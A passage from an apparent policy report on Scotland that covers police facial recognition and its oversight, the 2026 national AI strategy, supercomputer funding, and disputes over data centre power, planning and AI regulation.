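Ministers have said they want to close this gap. On 27 November 2026 they published the review of the commissioner's functions that the 2020 Act required. *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that they will ask for the UK Government's consent for him to oversee UK-wide police bodies in Scotland. They will also study whether to add prisons, which take inmates' fingerprints and photographs without this kind of independent oversight. They may consider public-space cameras later. Nothing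 changes until the UK Government agrees and ministers make the necessary regulations.

### Police Scotland's plans

Police Scotland returned to LFR in 2025, when it held a "national conversation" about the technology with the SPA and Plastow. The accompanying survey found the public split. That September the force said it would continue its work on LFR and concentrate on three possible uses. These include policing the night-time economy and finding vulnerable or missing people (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*).

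The search for a missing person is the easiest of these to defend. The watchlist could contain a single name, which would make false alerts very rare, and the benefit to that person could be great. The police would still have to scan everyone who passed. A large watchlist for a city centre on a Saturday night would produce more false alerts, and the police would have to justify each category of person on it.

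The police have since considered using LFR at football matches. After disorder at a Scottish Cup tie at Ibrox, the home of Rangers, in March 2026, the police inspectorate called for stronger measures to keep banned supporters out of grounds, and also commented on using LFR against crowd trouble. Neil Gray, the justice secretary, raised those comments with the chief constable, Jo Farrell, in August. *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the minutes, in which Farrell replied that other forces already used LFR and that it could help to identify high-risk individuals. She said the force was giving it "active consideration", but that any proposal would need a business case and would have to go through the SPA. The minutes record no response from Gray.

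A list of banned supporters is at least a definite watchlist, and a turnstile is a better place for a camera than an open street. But in 2020 MSPs had called LFR unnecessary and disproportionate at this kind of event. They had also heard of research at Scottish football matches in which hand-held and body-worn police cameras damaged relations with fans, some of whom found the filming intimidating and provocative. Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reports that the Scottish Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, sees "little point" in spending millions on LFR unless officers also get new powers to remove face coverings from suspects. Such powers would make LFR considerably more intrusive than a camera that people walk past.

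Police Scotland planned a demonstration of current LFR technology for November 2026. Insiders described it as internal and said it would not affect the public. The force intended to use what it learned in any submission to the SPA. By early December, there seem to have been no reports of the outcome or of an SPA decision to approve LFR.

The police in Scotland already search for faces in another way, and they want to try a third kind of software that leaves faces out. The three are easy to confuse:

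| Technology | What it compares | When | Position in Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Faces on camera with a watchlist | In real time | Under consideration |
| Retrospective facial search | A face in a stored image with a police database | After the event | In use, with a UK-wide roll-out due to start in 2026-27 |
| Video search in Aberdeen | Objects in recorded footage | After the event | Proposed three-month pilot that excludes facial recognition |

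In a retrospective facial search, an officer might take a picture of a suspect from a shop's camera and look for the same face in the UK's Police National Database. The officer starts with a suspect, so the search is narrower than LFR. The main problem is that forces in England and Wales had kept pictures in the database of people who were never convicted, even though a court ruled in 2012 that keeping such pictures indefinitely was unlawful. Police Scotland uploads pictures only of people it has charged, and deletes those of anyone a court acquits, but Sloan accepted that a Scottish search could still turn up an innocent person from elsewhere. Accuracy is a concern here too. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests in which the database's software, at a low threshold, produced far more false matches for black and Asian people than for white people.

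The Aberdeen pilot would use BriefCam software on cameras covering Marischal College, the city council's headquarters, so that officers could search hours of recordings more quickly. BriefCam can also recognise faces, but the proposal excludes that function. Only that restriction separates the pilot from facial recognition, so it would be important for someone outside the force to check that officers kept to it. Scotland's national strategy for public-space cameras dates from 2011. Liang (2026), in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*, reports that Plastow wants a new one because the current strategy has not kept up with video analysis and LFR.

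### The case for and against a statute

The Scottish Government regards the use of a new technology as "an operational matter for the chief constable", under the scrutiny of the SPA. The force must comply with data protection law, the European Convention on Human Rights and Plastow's Code. In June 2026 the government added that it intended to ensure police use of facial recognition was lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

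There is a reasonable case for this. Politicians in the UK are not supposed to direct police operations, and existing law sets real limits. The *Bridges* judgment also gives ministers some support, because the Court of Appeal did not say that only an Act of Parliament could make LFR lawful. Clear, published police policies specifying who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go might have been enough.

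William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, accepts that current law does not stop Police Scotland from buying and using LFR. He worries that, without a statute, the force itself would decide what counts as necessary and proportionate, while the UK Government is preparing legislation for England and Wales and the EU has its AI Act. He told O'Sullivan that this left Scotland in a "perilous position". He called Plastow's Code "a poor substitute for primary legislation" and questioned whether it would cover LFR. It seems that it would, because the 2020 Act defines biometric data as information about a person's physical characteristics that can establish who they are, and a face template fits that description. His stronger point is that broad principles leave the hardest decisions to the organisation that wants to use the technology.

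Plastow also wants a statute, but he advises MSPs to use it to give the force "proportionate and equitable access" to technology such as LFR. He has argued that without a statute, a UK force using LFR in Scotland would fall outside his oversight. This is the weaker part of his case, because a Scottish Act might need the UK Government's agreement before it could bind those forces, just as the extension of his own remit does. Plastow (2026) told Holyrood's justice committee in June that he expected to bring a revised Code into effect in late 2026 or early 2027. Revising the Code is quicker than passing an Act, but he described the changes as minor.

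Police Scotland argues that it has a duty to use new tools that protect people. David Ferry, an assistant chief constable, also acknowledges that the public wants "assurance, governance and scrutiny". A statute would not necessarily hinder the force. In 2020 Sloan wanted a legal framework to keep public consent, and the SPA's interim chief executive called a clear legal basis "essential". The inspectorate warned the same inquiry that without specific rules, any use of LFR in Scotland would very probably end up in court. The Code has since reduced that risk but not removed it.

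Civil liberties groups have the most fundamental objection. Ferris told MSPs that LFR could never be compatible with human rights, because it takes biometric data from everyone in view, often without their knowledge. Matthew Rice of the Open Rights Group warned that people who feel watched change their behaviour, which matters most at a protest. The police could fairly reply that a short deployment with a small watchlist to find a missing child is far from mass surveillance, but that argument is much less convincing for a permanent network of cameras. No Scottish statute currently distinguishes between these uses, though one could do so or ban LFR altogether. Angela Daly, then at the University of Strathclyde, doubted that even a statutory code could help if the public had not already accepted mass monitoring.

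After years of police use, England and Wales are about to get a statute on facial recognition. The UK Government's Police Reform Bill is to set rules on necessity and proportionality and create a regulator with power to enforce them. The plan also covers other public services, includes a code for businesses and lets Parliament add new technologies later. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes it in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he notes that the government hasn't yet explained how it will define necessity and proportionality, which rules will be in the Act and which only in a code, or whether the regulator will have enough money. Police forces are going ahead in the meantime. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned its first deployment, in Bath, for 25 November, before the Bill had reached Parliament.

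Scotland can still legislate before its police use live facial recognition (LFR), and the arguments for a statute are stronger than those for leaving the decision to the chief constable. An Act could list the purposes for which the police may use LFR, say who may go on a watchlist, and require independent approval and published error rates for each deployment. The chief constable would still decide when to use LFR within those limits, so operational independence is a weak reason not to legislate. Data protection law is reserved, so Holyrood could not change it, and the test of strict necessity would apply whatever the Act allowed.

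## 2024 to 2026: supercomputers, data centres and the second AI strategy

### The national supercomputer

EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, runs ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer. Researchers across the country use it for problems too big for their own universities' machines, such as modelling the climate or the behaviour of new materials. ARCHER2 splits each calculation among about 750,000 processor cores working at the same time. It has hardly any GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, so it suits simulation much better than building large AI models.

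In October 2023 the UK's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer. Such a machine can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, about 50 times as many as ARCHER2 manages on the standard speed test. Labour won the election of July 2024 and cancelled the project within a month. It withdrew £800 million for the machine and £500 million for other AI computing, saying that the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer.

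In June 2025 the same Labour government changed course and committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The AI strategy that Lochhead sent to MSPs in March 2026 describes the planned centre as "one of the most powerful AI research systems in the world", but doesn't call it exascale. The university had not opened it by then. Holyrood had no vote on the cancellation or the new funding, because the money comes from the UK's research budget.

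### The strategy of March 2026

The Scottish Government published its second AI strategy on 20 March 2026, seven weeks before a Holyrood election. It aims for "responsible and inclusive growth across our economy" and benefits at every level of society. The 2021 strategy had trust and ethics in its title. The new one keeps the OECD principles, but its emphasis is different. The foreword, by Lochhead and Kate Forbes, then deputy first minister, starts with the economy, the productivity gap and innovation, and covers the public's worries about fairness and jobs later.

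Ministers divided the work into eight "layers", called the AI Stack: users; adoption and skills; companies and products; research and development; data centres and infrastructure; semiconductors; data; and regulation. Data and regulation surround the other six in the diagram because they affect all of them. The layers are not listed in order of importance, and the Scottish Government expects to achieve its purpose if activity grows in every layer. The plan has three phases (2026-27, 2027-29 and 2029-31), each ending with an evaluation.

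In January 2026, Holyrood's Economy and Fair Work Committee, which had held an inquiry into AI and the economy, wrote to ministers asking for a more selective approach. It wanted them to back a few strengths instead of competing in every area, explain where limited money would go and why, and decide whether Scotland should try to lead the world in AI or mainly help its businesses adapt. In his reply, Lochhead pointed to the purpose statement, the eight layers and a list of strong sectors that runs from health care and finance to space and the creative industries. The list covers a large part of the economy, and he did not choose between leading and adapting.

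The committee also warned that "modest short-term funding" would not pay for change on the scale required. It accepted that Scotland's budget makes long commitments difficult, but asked for sustained investment over several years. Lochhead replied that a business case due by March 2027 could be expected to consider funding models, including multi-year ones. The strategy therefore began without a long-term budget, and its first year will be almost over before ministers have a plan to fund the other four. The committee also asked for urgent action on the shortage of specialist computing teachers. Lochhead responded by describing a curriculum review, which will not itself provide more teachers.

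### The £23 billion forecast

To make the case for the strategy, ministers cite an estimate that AI could add more than £23 billion a year to Scotland's GDP by 2035, about a tenth of current GDP. The Scottish Government credits the figure to GC Insight and says it depends on "the right investment and leadership", but does not say how much investment. The estimate is for the whole economy, so much of the gain would presumably come from ordinary businesses that use AI. ITPro's *Scottish government sets out AI plans for the next five years* wrongly describes the £23 billion as the possible extra worth of the AI sector.

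GC Insight also gives a total of £140.75 billion for 2025 to 2035. That total and the £23 billion figure fit a gain that starts at about £2 billion in 2025 and rises by about £2 billion a year. AI would then already be adding about £4 billion in 2026, which seems early. The strategy reports that only 30.7% of businesses use AI, and that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, thinks productivity benefits could begin to appear within the next decade. The £23 billion is better read as an optimistic scenario than as a prediction.

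### AI Scotland and the first phase

The Scottish Government leads AI Scotland with The Data Lab, ScotlandIS (the technology trade body) and the public agencies that support business in different parts of the country. AI Scotland is not yet a separate organisation, and the business case has to recommend a permanent form for it, such as a non-profit company. Ministers also promised an Expert Advisory Board of business leaders, technical experts and "AI champions" to evaluate the programme and advise on the business case.

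ITPro gives the end of March 2027 as the deadline for the first phase. With less than four months left, the main promises stand as follows:

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger adoption programme for small firms | Running, with £1.8 million for its second year |
| Expert Advisory Board | Unclear, with no reported appointments |
| Future Jobs Panel, to assess AI's effect on work | Unclear, with no reported appointments |
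| Business case for AI Scotland | Due by March 2027 |
| Report on the need for AI regulation in Scotland | Due by March 2027 |
| Guidance on what makes a data centre "green" | In preparation |

A late start would matter most for the advisory board. If the board has not yet met, it will have little time to influence the business case.

The adoption programme is the most visible result so far. Its first year, 2025-26, cost nearly £1 million. More than 500 small and medium-sized firms took part, over 160 received hands-on help, mentoring or money to explore a project, and over 80 worked out a first use for AI. The Data Lab's *New funding to help Scottish SMEs* (2026) reports that the Data Lab's share of the work reached more than 375 organisations, and that Ben Macpherson, the innovation minister, announced the £1.8 million in August. O'Sullivan's *Two new AI initiatives for business launched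 in the Highlands* (2026) reports that the new round in the Highlands and Islands offers up to 15 places on a series of workshops, and an online mentoring session for each of 40 organisations.

Scotland has over 300,000 small firms, so a programme of this size can provide examples for others but will hardly change the national figures. One government example, the manufacturer EGG Lighting, replaced paper forms with AI-assisted digital ones and drafts its marketing with AI. It has avoided an estimated £40,000 to £60,000 in costs. Firms that volunteer are probably keener than most, so the average firm might gain less.

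Government support for young technology companies began before either AI strategy. In 2020 ministers asked Mark Logan, a former chief operating officer of the flight-search company Skyscanner, how Scotland could produce more successful start-ups. His review recommended better computing education in schools and a national network to train and support founders. The network became Techscaler, which opened in 2022 with £42 million of public money. Progress in schools has been slower, judging by the committee's complaint about computing teachers more than five years later.

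Wordsmith AI, an Edinburgh company that makes legal software, reached a valuation of $100 million 18 months after its launch, which is believed to be a Scottish record. A valuation reflects investors' hopes and does not show that a company is profitable. Chemify, the Glasgow chemistry company, has more tangible results. It has opened a £12 million automated facility in Maryhill, and the Scottish Government says that it has cut development times from months to days on selected projects.

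### The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone

The largest sums in the strategy are for data centres, and nearly all of that money is private. In January 2026 Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, announced an AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire, a former coal and steel area south-east of Glasgow. The UK Government selects these zones to speed up the building of AI data centres. Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'* puts the investment at £5 million from the state and £8.2 billion from the private sector. The main companies are DataVita, a Scottish data-centre operator, and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. DataVita has applied for permission to build a third data centre at Chapelhall, near Airdrie (Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*).

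Far less than £8.2 billion has visibly arrived. In August 2026 DataVita secured about £300 million in loans for two data centres, from lenders that include the publicly owned Scottish National Investment Bank (listed in Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres*). Taxpayers carry much of the risk, because the UK Government's National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million, or 80%, of the £252.5 million that three commercial banks are lending. Dell, the computer maker, is moving its Scottish team to the site, but *Dell joins Lanarkshire AI park* (Salvador, 2026) reports that nobody has disclosed how much Dell will invest or how many new jobs it will create.

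The Scottish strategy promises more than 3,400 new jobs in the zone, including 800 "high-value" roles in AI and digital infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) uses the looser phrase "support more than 3,400 jobs". If the 800 are the lasting technical jobs, the private investment is about £10 million per job. Data centres need far more people to build them than to run them, so the local benefit depends heavily on other things, such as the 15-year community fund that the developers have promised.

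The zone's power supply is in dispute. The UK Government asked applicants for Growth Zone status to show that they could obtain at least 500 megawatts by 2030. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation alleged the Lanarkshire development had misrepresented its plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to the site. If the renewable supply is smaller or later than promised, the data centres will have to draw more from the grid or grow more slowly.

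### Power, water and the meaning of "green"

Developers have proposed several other large sites. The best documented is at Larbert, near Falkirk, where the energy developer Apatura wants to build a 300 MW data centre on 55 acres of a disused business park. *Large datacentre planning applications to face new environmental impact assessments* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the plans mention nearly £1 billion of investment and thousands of jobs. Apatura also has plans for Ravenscraig, a former steelworks site in Lanarkshire.

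The strategy lists a £15 billion AI park in North Ayrshire with up to 6,400 GPUs. That would be over £2 million per GPU, but a GPU costs tens of thousands of pounds, so the two figures are very unlikely to refer to the same stage of the project.

At full power all year, the Larbert site would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, equal to nearly 7% of the record 38.4 TWh that Scotland generated from renewable sources in 2024. The site's 2.6 TWh would supply almost a million homes, and Scotland has about 2.5 million households. Data centres rarely run at full power all year, but at 70% of full power its use would equal almost 5% of that renewable output.

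There is still a good argument for building data centres in Scotland. On windy days the grid can't carry all of Scotland's wind power south, so wind farms are paid to switch off. A data centre north of the bottleneck could use some of that electricity. But it also needs power when the wind drops, and then it competes with homes and industry for whatever is available. Scotland will need more electricity anyway as heating and transport move away from fossil fuels.

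Stop Climate Chaos Scotland's *New developments regarding hyperscale data centres* (2026), a letter to ministers from a coalition of over 70 groups, calls for an independent study of the combined effect of all the proposed sites on the grid and on Scotland's legally binding climate targets. This is reasonable because a study of one site can't show whether the grid could cope with ten. The letter also calls for a public list of every proposal, including those that have a grid offer but no planning application yet.

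Water is probably a smaller problem for data centres in Scotland than in drier countries, although this depends on the site and the cooling system. Scottish Water, the public water company, advises developers on where to build and encourages them to reuse treated wastewater or circulate water in a closed loop. Saving water can mean using more electricity for cooling. Waste heat could warm nearby homes, and ministers have promised to look for data centre sites close to planned heating networks.

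Ministers have backed "green" data centres since 2021 and gave them favoured status in national planning policy in 2023. *What makes a data centre 'green'?* (Dobson, 2026) reports that they have never clearly defined the term. Dobson obtained documents in which a developer lobbied the government to endorse the developer's own definition. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland argues that the planning policy mentions green data centres only in connection with fibre broadband, and that the favoured status should not extend to "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites built for cloud computing and AI.

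Almost any data centre could qualify under a definition that only requires its owner to buy certificates for as much renewable electricity as the site uses in a year. Very few would if the owner had to pay for new wind or solar power and match the site's demand hour by hour.

### The planning pause and the grid

Opposition to new data centres grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In July the Scottish National Party, which runs the Scottish Government, voted for a freeze on all of them, and Stan (2026), in *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*, warned that this could hold up the Lanarkshire zone. The party vote didn't bind ministers, who took smaller steps. In August they ordered councils to tell them about every new data centre application within seven days of validating it. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026), announced on 16 September, requires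 an environmental impact assessment for any new data centre above 50 MW. Until then, whether one was needed had depended on the case. Later that day MSPs backed a pause on decisions about hyperscale data centres until national planning guidance was ready, according to Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026).

The vote for a pause is not legally binding. Two weeks later, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wrote that the pause appeared to rest on a voluntary agreement between the developer and the council. Falkirk Council had been due to decide on Larbert on 4 October, before the guidance was ready. Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, told MSPs that the new rule on assessments covered existing applications as well, but the text of the direction mentions only new ones. Ministers could strengthen the pause, because planning law lets them take over an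 application from a council and decide it themselves.

Arthur, a Labour MP, expects the guidance by the end of the year and says it will define a green data centre (Arthur (2026), in the blog post *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains*). On 24 November, after about 6,000 people had protested in Edinburgh, Goodlad was still working on it. She blamed some of the public's worry on misinformation, but said the government should take its time to "get it right" and that communities with data centres should benefit from them (O'Sullivan (2026), in *'We need to take the public with us on AI'*). She gave no figure for the benefit. The campaigners have suggested payments into a national wealth fund.

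Even good guidance will settle only the planning questions, because the electricity grid is reserved to Westminster. The National Energy System Operator, a public body that plans Britain's electricity system, manages the queue of projects waiting for a connection. The Scottish Government can lobby it and the UK Government for faster connections but can't order one. Falkirk Council could approve the Larbert data centre, and the project could still wait years for power. In Lanarkshire, the UK Government could arrange a connection for a building that North Lanarkshire Council then refuses, because Growth Zone status leaves planning decisions with Scottish councils. The campaigners want ministers to say so publicly.

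### Relations with the UK Government on AI law

In the strategy, ministers promised to press the UK Government to write the five OECD principles into law in a way that also allows closer alignment with the EU's AI Act. The principles are broad, and a UK statute might only require existing regulators to take account of them. The EU Act is far more detailed and puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with further duties for models it classes as a "systemic risk".

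The Scottish Government argues that companies from a country without AI legislation carry a heavier burden when they sell into one that has it, because they have to prove that they comply. This argument is only partly convincing, because a Scottish company with customers in the EU must follow the EU AI Act whatever the UK does, and at present that is the only AI statute it has to follow. A similar UK law would help the company mainly if the EU agreed to accept British checks. The stronger reason for alignment with the EU is that people in Scotland would get some of the same protection.

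Andy Burnham, now prime minister, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. He wants to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek that agreement, so a bill in time for the first phase of the Scottish strategy looks very unlikely. Burnham wants new commitments on human control, which the OECD principles cover only in general terms. Scottish ministers could still reply that those principles are already international and that the G20 endorsed a version of them in 2019.

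Scottish ministers can finish their review of whether devolved areas need extra safeguards without waiting for the UK government. They have said they will use the review to show closer alignment with the EU AI Act, and may test rule changes in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which regulators can see how a new rule works. For example, the Act treats AI that evaluates pupils' learning as high-risk, and Holyrood could place duties similar to the Act's on Scottish schools and exam bodies without a UK bill.
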